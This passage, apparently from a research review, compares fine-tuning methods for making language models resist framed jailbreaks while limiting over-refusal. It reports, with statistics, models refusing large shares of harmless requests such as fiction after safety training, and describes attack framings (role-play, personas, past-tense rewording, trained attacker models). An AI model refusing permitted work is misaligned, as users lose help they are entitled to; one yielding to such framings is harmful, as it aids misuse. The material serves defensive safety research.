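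For the mixed version, the researchers alternated the same harmful prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of framed harmless prompts that the model had answered. Any difference between the two versions therefore comes from the harmless half. A control version used only plain harmless prompts with the model's own replies, to show what fine-tuning does without any attacks. They also replaced the hardest harmful prompts with a random selection, and repeated everything on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives results on framed prompts from WildJailbreak and plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

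| Training prompts | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: refusals, framed harmless | 8B: refusals, plain harmless | 3B: harmful answers | 3B: refusals, framed harmless | 3B: refusals, plain harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Plain harmless (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest framed harmful | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
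| Hardest framed harmful + framed harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random framed harmful + framed harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on the hardest attacks alone made the 8B model refuse 83.8% of framed harmless prompts and 32.0% of plain ones. Mixing harmful and harmless framed prompts reduced these figures to 49.0% and 14.3%, both still well above where they started. The mix contained no plain harmless prompts, which may be why the model still refused so many of them.

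Training the 8B control model only on ordinary requests raised its refusals of framed harmless prompts by 10 points, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of the 61-point rise after training on attacks. A longer control run, matched to the mixed versions, refused 30.5%, about the same as the version that mixed in random attacks. On the framed harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, however, the control refused far fewer than that version (24.2% against 39.8%). Control training also cut the 3B model's harmful answers from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the attacks may not account for all of that model's improvement.

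Mixing looks less favourable on a second set of attacks, the framed harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. Before any further training, the 8B model gave harmful answers to these prompts 3.2% of the time. Training on the hardest attacks alone reduced this to 0.3%, but the mixed version reduced it only to 2.9%, so mixing removed nearly all of the protection. Training on a random selection of attacks raised the rate to 4.4%.

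Why did mixing repair so much less than in 2024? The studies differ in several ways, and neither isolated the cause:

- **Starting point.** Without safety data, the 2024 model refused 0.8% of framed harmless prompts. It learned when to refuse and when to answer at the same time. Llama-3-8B already refused 22.4%, so the new data had to correct an existing habit.
- **Amount of data.** The 2024 model trained on 50,000 framed harmless prompts and 300,000 general instructions. The 8B model trained on 1,194 framed harmless prompts and no general instructions, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters.
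- **Difficulty.** The researchers chose the harmful prompts for difficulty but not the harmless ones. They sampled four replies to each harmless prompt and discarded the prompt if all four were refusals. This removed about 9% of them, including those the model most needed to learn to answer.

Model size probably matters too. After the same treatment, the 3B model refused more framed harmless prompts than the 8B model, although it had refused fewer beforehand. Small models may be worse at telling disguised attacks from harmless imitations.

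### What the rates mean for 10,000 requests

The researchers argue that the mixed versions offer a better trade-off than training on attacks alone. But the mixed versions do worse on one error and better on the other, so the choice depends on how often each error would occur and how much it matters.

Suppose users send Llama-3-8B 10,000 framed requests, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. Before further training, the model would answer 11.5 of the harmful requests harmfully and refuse about 2,218 of the 9,900 harmless ones. After training on the hardest attacks alone, it would answer 2.1 of the harmful requests harmfully and refuse 8,296 of the harmless ones. The table shows the change for each version.

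| Training prompts | Harmful replies prevented | Refusals added | Refusals added per harmful reply prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random framed harmful + framed harmless | 3.6 | 752 | 209 |
| Hardest framed harmful + framed harmless | 6.4 | 2,633 | 411 |
| Hardest framed harmful | 9.4 | 6,079 | 647 |

Each further step toward safety adds more refusals per harmful reply prevented than the one before. Moving from the second row to the third prevents 3 more harmful replies and adds about 3,445 refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 1,150 for each harmful reply prevented. A developer should leave out the harmless prompts only if one harmful reply is worse than 1,150 such refusals.

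The result depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful:

refusals added per harmful reply prevented = (1 − h) × Δr / (h × Δa)

Here h is the harmful share, Δr is the rise in the over-refusal rate and Δa is the fall in the attack success rate. For the hardest attacks alone, Δr is 0.614 and Δa is 0.094. The formula then gives about 647 if h is 1%, about 59 if h is 10%, and only 6.5 if h is 50%. A trade that would be terrible in a product where harmful requests are rare can therefore look reasonable on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

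These rates may not carry over to real traffic. A novelist's request for a heist scene probably looks less like an attack than WildJailbreak's harmless prompts do, so a model would refuse it less often. The tests also used one reply per prompt, which underestimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Users who are refused can rephrase, so some of the 6,079 would get their answer on a second attempt. The 1% is also an assumption, and the true share will differ between a general chatbot and an app for interactive fiction.

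Errors also differ in severity. A refusal may delay a writer by a minute or end a long collaboration on a novel. A harmful reply may repeat information available in any library, or it may give someone the missing step toward a serious attack. WildJailbreak covers 13 categories of risk, and a single attack success rate gives a success in any category the same weight. A developer could reasonably accept 1,150 refusals to prevent one useful answer about a biological weapon, but not to prevent one offensive joke. This is a reason to choose the mix of harmful and harmless prompts separately for each kind of harm.

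### Why the harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones

Ordinary harmless data does surprisingly little to prevent over-refusal. The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe may explain why. If Xue and colleagues are right, a model should refuse harmless requests more often the more those requests resemble the harmful training data.

They tested this by rewriting their harmless versions of the training requests in three steps. The first changed only the wording, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several. After training on refusals alone, the model refused 100% of the lightly reworded requests and 96.39% of the most distant ones. When training also included ordinary harmless requests, refusals fell more steeply, from 70.56% to 45.38%. In a separate analysis of Llama 2's hidden states, the harmless requests that the model refused were also closer to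 the triggers than those it answered.

Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as training data. They compared training on 248 of these matched harmless requests, paired with answers, to training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows some results for a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed beforehand.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general requests | With 248 matched requests |
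|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals: everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refusals: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refusals: OR-Bench hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful answers: SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful answers: HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

With the general requests, the model refused nearly every school mathematics problem. The matched requests prevented almost all of these refusals with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model gave a few more harmful answers. Refusals were still above their original level on every test in the table, although Xue and colleagues write that they fell below it.

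How close the match was also affected the trade-off. Training on the versions with one detail removed raised refusals of everyday requests from 21.11% to 54.56% and lowered harmful answers on SorryBench from 7.95% to 3.46%.

This suggests that harmless stories should share the genre, characters and subject of the harmful ones, and that general chat data would not be a substitute. But the experiment used plain harmful requests, so it is an inference that a story opening would become a trigger in the same way.

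Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe a similar mechanism in mathematical terms. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If two prompts push them in similar directions, then learning to refuse one also makes the model more likely to refuse the other:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

x is the prompt in the training data, x′ is another prompt and K measures the similarity of their pushes. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts containing alarming words, and that it stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. The two refusal rates therefore rose together.

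As a simplified example of a mix, suppose K is 0.8 between two harmful stories or two harmless ones, 0.6 between a harmful and a harmless story, and 0.1 between a story and an ordinary chat. Assume also that each refusal in the training data pushes the model toward refusing a new prompt by K, and each answer pushes it away by K. With 100 refused harmful stories, the total push toward refusing a new harmless story is 100 × 0.6 = 60.

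| Training data | Push toward refusing a harmful story | Push toward refusing a harmless story |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 refused harmful stories | 80 | 60 |
| The same + 100 answered chats | 70 | 50 |
| The same + 100 answered harmless stories | 20 | −20 |

The last row adds harmless stories instead of chats. The stories have a much larger effect and reverse the sign of the push on harmless stories, but they also weaken the push toward refusing harmful ones. This is consistent with the rise in harmful answers when researchers mixed the data. If K between harmful and harmless stories were only 0.2, the same 200 examples would give 60 and −60, and the trade-off would almost disappear. These figures simplify real training, where pushes shrink as the model learns and K can change.

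Lu and colleagues tried to lower K directly. Before safety training, they added a stage that pushes apart the model's internal states for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble them. They compared this with adding the 250 harmless XSTest questions to the training data. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of harmless prompts after ordinary safety training, 53% with the added questions and 71% with the extra stage. Llama-3-8B answered 59% with or without the added questions and 85% with the extra stage. Average safety scores fell by at most two points on these models. Llama-3-8B also lost some general knowledge, including six points on one set of science questions.

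The added questions may have had so little effect because they made up only about 250 of the 21,250 examples and were not matched to the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues got a much larger effect with almost the same number, but their harmless examples were closely matched and counted for 80% of the training objective.

The same approach works on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) masked one word at a time to find the words that most influenced a model's refusals. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words. The table shows the effect of adding these requests for a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Over-refusal is averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest.

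| Training method | Over-refusal, without → with matched prompts | Safe replies to WildJailbreak attacks, without → with matched prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.7% → 28.0% | 84.8% → 76.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.3% → 28.7% | 100% → 100% |

The matched prompts removed most of the over-refusal under reinforcement learning without reducing safety on this test, but they made the model less safe under supervised fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues picked words at random instead of choosing them deliberately, over-refusal was higher (35.3%) and only 62.8% of the replies to attacks were safe.

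When they ran reinforcement learning without the matched prompts, the reward rose quickly during the first 40 steps and then stayed near its maximum, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this increase. The over-refusal tests don't contain role-play or attack tactics, so they don't measure how this model would treat a harmless story.

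### How much of the data should be refusals

The clearest measurements of quantity come from a very simple framing, in which harmful requests are rephrased as questions about the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models often answered these requests. GPT-4o answered 1% of direct requests harmfully, but 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 such rewordings of each.

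"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. The number of refusals stayed fixed while the number of ordinary conversations varied. For refusals to make up 2% of the data, for example, the total had to be 19,700 examples. An attack counted as successful if any of 20 rewordings of a request worked.

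| Share of refusals in the data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Successful past-tense attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Raising the share from 2% to 5% stopped the remaining attacks, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 22%. Beyond 5%, the model became no safer and refusals kept rising. The 2% in the fourth row is one successful attack out of 50 test requests. The best share for this framing is probably between 2% and 5%, which the researchers did not test.

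The model may refuse harmless requests more often than this test shows. The 100 harmless test requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, but none were questions about the past. The training data also contained no set of harmless historical questions to balance the refusals. If the model had learned to refuse questions because they were in the past tense, it could have refused ordinary history questions without this test detecting it.

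Over-refusal does not depend only on the share of refusals in the training data. Refusals made up 20% of the data for the WildJailbreak model trained on all four types, and the model refused 8.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 32% of its harmless test requests, though refusals made up only 10% of its data. The models and tests differ, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that WildJailbreak matched its refusals with as many answers to similar prompts. The single stock refusal may also have contributed, since stock refusals increased over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments.

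Adding more data can help when the data is balanced. In a further experiment, *WildTeaming at Scale* found that 2,000 safety examples were enough for a large improvement. Scoring above 95% on a combined measure of handling harmful prompts safely and answering harmless ones required up to 60,000 safety examples, mixed with 150,000 general instructions.

When developing Llama 3, Meta also tried different proportions of adversarial prompts, borderline prompts and general helpfulness data, and measured both errors for each mix. It used more borderline examples in the most difficult risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe, and the larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Meta therefore used different mixes for different model sizes, both in supervised fine-tuning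 and in the preference data for DPO.

Meta did not publish the proportions, so other developers can copy the method but not the exact mix. The size effect fits the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which lost more in becoming safer than the 8B model did. Because of this effect, a developer who tunes a mix on a small model may end up with the wrong proportions for a large one.

### Which harmful prompts to include

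Adding randomly chosen safety data can make a model less safe. Fine-tuning a model for tasks such as mathematics or translation tends to weaken its refusals. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added one safety example to the fine-tuning data for every 100 task examples. After task training alone, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 20.24% of harmful test prompts, averaged over seven tasks. With random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, the figure rose to 59.23%. With examples chosen by the paper's own method, it was 13.70%.

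Their method looks for prompts that the model currently gets wrong. It compares the model's hidden state after a reply with its average state after refusals and its average state after harmful answers:

refusal score = cos(state, refusal average) − cos(state, harmful average)

priority = refusal score of the example reply − refusal score of the model's own reply

The cosine, written cos, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. If the example refusal and the model's own reply both score 0.3, the priority is 0 and the model would learn little from the example. If the model's own reply scores −0.2 instead, the priority is 0.5. The developer ranks all the examples by priority and keeps the highest.

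Much of the improvement over random selection probably comes from removing bad examples. Zhang and colleagues selected only from harmful requests paired with refusals, while random selection drew on the whole noisy dataset. Another method they compared applied the same filter but then sampled evenly across types of harm. It reached 27.89%, which covers more than two thirds of the difference between random selection (59.23%) and their own method (13.70%). With Aegis, another safety dataset, random examples already lowered the rate to 7.50%, and selected ones lowered it to 4.31%.

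A simpler test supports the idea that models learn more from hard examples. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same stock refusal. On all three models they tested, training on the prompts the model had answered led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had refused.

But they measured over-refusal only with XSTest, which did not reveal the damage in the WildJailbreak experiment. Even on XSTest, safer models generally refused more harmless questions. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports that, in the mixed versions for Llama-3-8B, choosing the hardest attacks instead of random ones cut harmful answers from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised refusals of framed harmless prompts from 30.0% to 49.0%. The researchers suggest that the easier attacks in the random selection helped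 the model make finer distinctions.

Another possibility is that the hardest attacks needed equally hard harmless prompts to balance them. Neither study selected harmless prompts for difficulty, and the four-reply filter removed those that Llama-3-8B refused every time. A developer could keep those prompts, have a stronger model write the missing answers, and use them alongside the hardest attacks.

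## How the training objective changes the trade-off

Both mixing experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the models only imitated example replies. Developers can instead train a model on preference pairs, teach it to treat framed and plain prompts alike, or reward and penalise the replies it writes. Training on the same framed prompts with one of these other objectives can produce a quite different balance between attack success and over-refusal.

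### Pairs built from a model's own replies

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared several objectives on the same prompts. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and generated framed versions of each, for example by adding role-play or burying the request in a list of harmless ones. Keeping only the framings that got past a refusal left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained models in four ways:

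- Token-level consistency training had the model imitate its own refusal of the plain request.
- DPO ranked that refusal above the model's own harmful answer.
- Activation-level consistency training used no replies. It made the model's hidden states on the framed prompt resemble those on the plain prompt.
- Imitation of an older model used refusals written by the previous generation of the model.

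The activation-level method minimises a squared distance:

loss = average of ‖h(framed) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is a hidden state of the model in training and h₀ is the matching state of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share. If a framing adds closing instructions after the request, the prompts may share little more than their last token. Chowdhury and colleagues found that closing instructions increased harmful answers more than any other single part of a role-play framing.

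The table shows results for two of the five models. The framed harmful prompts came from ClearHarm and WildGuardMix, the plain harmless prompts from XSTest, and the framed harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers: ClearHarm | Harmful answers: WildGuardMix | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
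| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model's replies | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Token-level | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
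| Gemma 3 27B | Activation-level | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model's replies | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

The untrained Gemini model gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the attacks and answered 93.8% of the harmless prompts, averaged over the two tests of each kind. Token-level consistency training reduced these figures to 5.7% and 75.5%, DPO to 5.8% and 73.8%, and activation-level consistency training to 38.1% and 88.3%. Combining the two kinds of consistency training was no better than token-level training alone.

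DPO and token-level training look almost equal on these averages, but DPO made Gemini refuse more of the framed harmless prompts and fewer of the XSTest questions. A developer who measured over-refusal only with XSTest would pick DPO, although it probably does more damage to role-play and fiction. The evidence for that damage is weak on Gemini because the confidence intervals overlap. On Gemma 3 27B, about half as many ClearHarm attacks worked after DPO as after token-level training, but the answer rate on framed harmless prompts was 13 points lower. On the older Gemma 2 27B, that gap was only 2 points.

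DPO may suppress harmless role-play more because it also makes the harmful answer less likely. Harmful and harmless answers in a role-play usually both start by taking on the character's voice, so making the harmful answer's first few words less likely could make the harmless answer less likely too. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Each row also shows only one setting of each method. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best combined score for safety on HarmBench and willingness to answer on OR-Bench. Other settings of token-level training made Gemini less safe but less likely to over-refuse.

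They also note that they added no harmless data because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect a suitable mix to fix the over-refusal, but the two mixing experiments only partly support this.

### Using pairs to make a model answer more

DPO can also correct over-refusal. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*, started with a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 7B that they had trained on 20,000 harmful prompts with safe replies. It refused 45.2% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in their test. They built new preference pairs in three steps:

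1. They gave the model other harmless prompts from OR-Bench and kept the 2,013 that it refused. Each refusal became the worse reply in a pair.
2. GPT-4o wrote eight replies to each of these prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo discarded any refusals. A reward model chose the most helpful of the rest as the better reply.
3. They added 166 pairs for harmful prompts, with GPT-4o's safest reply as the better one and its least safe reply as the worse one. They used only prompts for which a classifier rated one reply almost certainly safe and another almost certainly unsafe.

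After DPO on these 2,179 pairs, the model refused 15.0% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. The share of safe replies to harmful OR-Bench prompts fell only from 98.5% to 97.9%. On XSTest, refusals of harmless questions fell from 7.2% to 6.0%.

In about 92% of Karaman and colleagues' pairs, the better reply answered the request and the worse one refused it. Irpan and colleagues used only pairs in which the refusal was better. Whether DPO makes a model overcautious therefore depends heavily on whether the pairs favour answering or refusing. Karaman and colleagues also used pairs whose replies differed in exactly the behaviour they wanted to change, whereas Razin and colleagues had trouble with pairs of near-identical refusals.

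A developer could do the same for fiction by collecting harmless stories that a model refuses to write and having a stronger model write them. But *POROver* is not evidence that this would work. Its over-refusal tests contain little fiction, and its harmful test prompts have no adversarial framings, so a rise in successful role-play attacks could have gone unnoticed.

### When training data outlives its guideline

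Stored replies can go out of date when a developer changes the guideline they follow, or when they come from a model much weaker than the one in training. Irpan and colleagues call these problems specification staleness and capability staleness.

When a guideline changes, as with OpenAI's move to safe completions, a developer using consistency training would first teach the model the new behaviour on plain prompts. The developer would then use the model's new replies to those prompts as targets for the framed versions, so nobody would have to rewrite the framed examples by hand.

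The same is true of preference pairs if a developer regenerates both replies with the current model, as Irpan and colleagues did for DPO, because the benefit comes from fresh replies under either objective. The benefit also depends on the model handling the plain request correctly. If the model answers a harmful plain request, consistency training can make it answer the framed version too, so the researchers removed such cases.

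The evidence is mixed on whether training on an older model's replies makes a model worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87.5% of the framed harmless prompts when trained on refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 73.1% when trained on its own, but it was also easier to attack. Gemma 3 27B over-refused far more when trained on an older model's replies than on its own. All three models tested scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when trained on an older model's replies.

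A larger gap between the two models may matter more. Karaman and colleagues found that Phi-3 refused 94.4% of harmless OR-Bench prompts after training on 2,000 safe replies from GPT-3.5, but only 45.2% after training on 20,000 from GPT-4o. They suggest that GPT-4o's more detailed replies to harmful prompts made the model less cautious, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock refusals encourage over-refusal. However, Phi-3 needed more of the GPT-4o replies to become equally safe.

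### Combining pairs with consistency

A developer does not have to choose between DPO and consistency training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, combined three objectives to protect models against harmful requests framed with a persona:

loss = DPO loss + α · imitation loss + λ · D(plain ‖ persona)

The DPO part used 10,000 pairs with personas and 10,000 without. The imitation part used 15,000 ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that look harmful, to limit over-refusal. The constants α and λ set the weight of each part. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's replies to the persona prompt have moved from its replies to the plain one:

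D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)]

P is the probability of each reply to the plain prompt, and Q is the probability of each reply to the persona prompt. To simplify, suppose the only possible replies are a refusal and an answer. If the model refuses the plain prompt with probability 0.95 and the persona prompt with probability 0.2, D is about 1.34. If training raises the probability of refusing the persona prompt to 0.9, D falls to about 0.02.

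The table compares results on personas from a separate search that supplied none of the training data. The figures for harmful answers are averages over seven test sets, and those for refusals are averages over five sets of harmless prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: refusals, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals, harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
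| None | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| All three parts | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

DPO prevented fewer attacks than supervised fine-tuning here, but in the DeepMind experiments it usually prevented at least as many as token-level training. The objective alone does not predict which model will be safer. The consistency part helped, but the other two parts accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. Without the consistency part, 9.9% of Qwen's answers and 7.2% of Llama's were harmful.

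Li and colleagues conclude that the combination avoids the heavy over-refusal caused by supervised fine-tuning. This is true for Qwen but not for Llama, which refused slightly more harmless prompts after the combined training than after any other. Scores on CharacterEval, a test of role-playing ability, hardly changed for either model.

Training a model to behave consistently in one situation can make it less safe in another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its replies. After this training, its rate of harmful answers to ClearHarm attacks rose from 49% to 87%. The model seems to have learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a persistent attacker.

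Their results also cast doubt on how reliably token-level training stops jailbreaks. When they used this method to train the same model on jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same (51%), while Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0%. Each group generated its own training data, which may explain part of the difference.

In a further experiment, Gautam and colleagues studied personas that a model adopts after reading facts about someone's life. They trained the model on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, each paired with the model's usual reply. After token-level training, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 test personas, which included harmless cultural figures. Keeping its own identity was reasonable, since the prompts did not ask for role-play. But the result suggests that training against one dangerous persona can affect how a model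 treats harmless ones.

### Training on the model's current replies

Token-level consistency training shows the model finished refusals, but not what to do after it has started to go along with a role-play. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues address this by training the model on replies it writes during training (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026).

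The model in training sees the framed prompt and writes a reply. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. For each token, the method compares the two:

δ = log π(token | framed prompt, reply so far) − log π₀(token | plain prompt, reply so far)

π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. Suppose the model starts its reply to a role-play with "Sure", which had a probability of 0.6. If the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.01 after the plain request, δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes the word less likely. If the model instead starts with an apology that had a probability of 0.3, and the frozen copy gives it 0.9, δ is about −1.1 and training makes the apology more likely. Because the replies are the model's own, it also gets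 corrections partway through a harmful answer.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests in role-play and other scenarios, then tested them on different requests. Against a fixed set of attacks, the new method and token-level training did about equally well. Both reduced harmful answers from 32–38% to at most 4.1%.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. Each attacker trained on 15 requests and was tested on 83 others, with eight sessions of up to five attempts per request. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

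| Model | No training | Token-level | On-policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ from those elsewhere in the paper. According to the abstract, token-level training defended against 87% of attacks on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded against 87% of requests. The introduction's figure is almost certainly the defence rate mislabelled as the attack success rate. The results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%. The appendix figures average 9.6% and are probably the most reliable, because they correspond to whole numbers of requests (14, 10 and 0 out of 83). In every version of the figures, the on-policy models resisted nearly every attack.

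The new method's advantage over token-level training is therefore much smaller than the introduction implies, and there was none on GPT-OSS-20B. Token-level training cut that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 90.6% to 6.8%, so the model may have given no harmful answers partly because it could no longer give useful ones. The comparison may also favour the new method, because Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for token-level training, which may have contributed to this loss of ability.

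On-policy training preserved most of GPT-OSS-20B's ability in mathematics, with a score of 88.4%. But Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as far as with token-level training, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 57.1% to 37.9%. These drops are too large to call minimal, as the paper's title does. The method also needs more computation, since the model must write new replies throughout training. Han and colleagues did not compare it with DPO.

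### When a story changes the request

One of Han and colleagues' examples raises a problem for consistency training in general. The plain prompt asks for a phishing script. The framed version asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim and tries to get banking details or passwords. After token-level training, Qwen3-8B begins the scene with a woman on the phone to someone who appears to be calling from her bank. Han and colleagues present the model's refusal after on-policy training as the success. In that response, it explains that fraud is illegal and unethical and suggests a more positive subject for the film.

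Consistency training treats the framing as irrelevant. One way to test that assumption is to ask whether a reply that satisfies the user would have to contain the content requested in the plain prompt.

| Framed request | What would satisfy it | Is the framing irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| A boastful expert must give instructions for making an illegal drug | The instructions | Yes |
| A character in a novel sells counterfeit goods, and the user asks for the methods and steps | Mainly the methods and steps | Mostly |
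| A scammer in a film phones a victim | A convincing scene, with or without a usable script | No |

The drug request has the same answer with or without the boastful expert, so the refusal of the plain prompt is a good target. Han and colleagues use a training example much like the counterfeiting request, and the story adds little there too. The film request differs because a scene can leave out most of the phishing script, as the novelist's vivid scene does, while any script that satisfied the plain request would be usable for phishing. If the model copies the plain prompt's refusal, it loses this safe reply.

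The case for refusing anyway is that the film request came from a set of attacks designed to obtain the script, and it asks for the scammer's dialogue, the part someone could reuse. If nearly everyone who sent such a request wanted to commit fraud, refusing would do little harm. But a screenwriter could send the same words, and the model cannot distinguish the two from the text. It can still control how much of the script it writes, an approach that both OpenAI's current rules and the real-world-use guideline favour.

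Li and colleagues argue that a persona should affect style but not safety decisions. They assume the harmful intent stays fixed, which makes sense when a persona is attached to a harmful request. In fiction, it is often hard to tell whether the request still has that intent.

On-policy training could use a better target than the plain refusal. In a separate experiment on everyday hazards, Han and colleagues gave the frozen model the user's request plus a relevant safety fact, and instructed it to help and include the warning. The model in training received only the request. A developer could give the frozen model the film request with an instruction to write the scene but leave out a usable script. The model in training would then learn to write safe scenes instead of refusing. Han and colleagues did not try this with fiction, and it would work only if the frozen model could follow the instruction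 reliably.

### Searching for both kinds of error

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to find both harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. The attacker starts with 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless plain prompts from WildJailbreak and rewrites them in ten styles, including role play. Training alternates between the attacker and the defender, which is the model meant to become safer.

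The defender's reward has two parts. One depends on whether its reply is safe, and the other on whether it was right to refuse. If each part is worth one point, the possible totals are:

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Safety | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
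| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Unsafe answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A defender that refused everything would get the full reward on harmful prompts but none on harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite reward, so it gains by finding harmless rewrites that the defender refuses. Training therefore includes a search for harmless prompts as hard as the attacks, which the earlier experiments on hard attacks lacked.

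The reward still works badly for the film scene. If the system classifies the request as harmful, a scene without a usable script scores 0 and a refusal scores 2. The over-refusal penalty discourages refusals of harmless prompts, but it doesn't reward the model for finding a safe way to fulfill one that looks dangerous.

Yu and colleagues also try to stop the attacker from repeating itself. They divide attacks into 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles, and pay a bonus for using combinations that are still rare:

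bonus = increase in variety from this attack / largest increase any attack could bring

Variety is measured as entropy, which is highest when attacks are spread evenly over the 120 combinations. The attacker gets close to the full bonus for an attack in the rarest combination and none for an attack that adds no variety. Without this bonus, the attacker used only 34.7% of the combinations.

A defender can forget how to handle old attacks as it learns to handle new ones, so the system stores successful attacks and reuses them. It estimates how dangerous each one still is from its record of s successes and f failures:

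estimated danger = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack enters the store with one success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 2/3. If it then fails three times, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the system can discard the attack. Results also lose weight as they age, because the defender keeps changing. When the researchers removed the store, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as against the full system.

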